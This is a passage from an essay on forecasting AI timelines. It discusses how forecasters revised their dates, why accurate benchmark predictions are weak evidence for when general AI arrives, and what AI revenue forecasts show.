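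Allowing for unknown errors in a forecast is difficult. In August, Lifland made his forecast later than the model's because models can leave out obstacles. He had done the same in 2025, when the model's forecast for an AI somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. In August he still thought the 2030 date looked more accurate, but the next big surprise pointed to earlier dates. Unknown errors can shift a date either way, although a date only a year away has far more room to move later than earlier.

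Both readings are partly right. The forecasters responded sensibly to important news, and the news showed that their model had been wrong about something they still cannot identify. Their median dates have repeatedly moved by a year or more within a few months, so the 2027 date will probably move too.

### Why good benchmark forecasts are only partial evidence

People who predict AI test scores well may not be good at predicting when general AI will arrive. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates predicted the 2025 test scores slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on test scores therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either group's dates for general AI.

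Forecasters can agree on when AI will pass certain tests but disagree on how soon general AI will follow. Suppose two people correctly predict that AI will master a set of research tasks in 2027, but one expects general AI a year later and the other fifteen years later. Their benchmark records will be identical despite the fourteen-year gap between their dates for general AI. Epoch AI describes such a disagreement between Lifland and Erdil. The survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, but RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems with clear goals and quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

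Some early AI researchers believed that a machine that could play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Even a perfect forecast of that date would have been a poor guide to general AI, because the winning machine could do little besides play chess. Similarly, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem about 28 years before researchers expected one, but that doesn't justify moving their forecasts for general AI 28 years earlier.

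Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers usually pay for work they find useful. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected AI to transform the world soon had underestimated it. But revenue can grow quickly while AI does only a small part of most jobs. Todd points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
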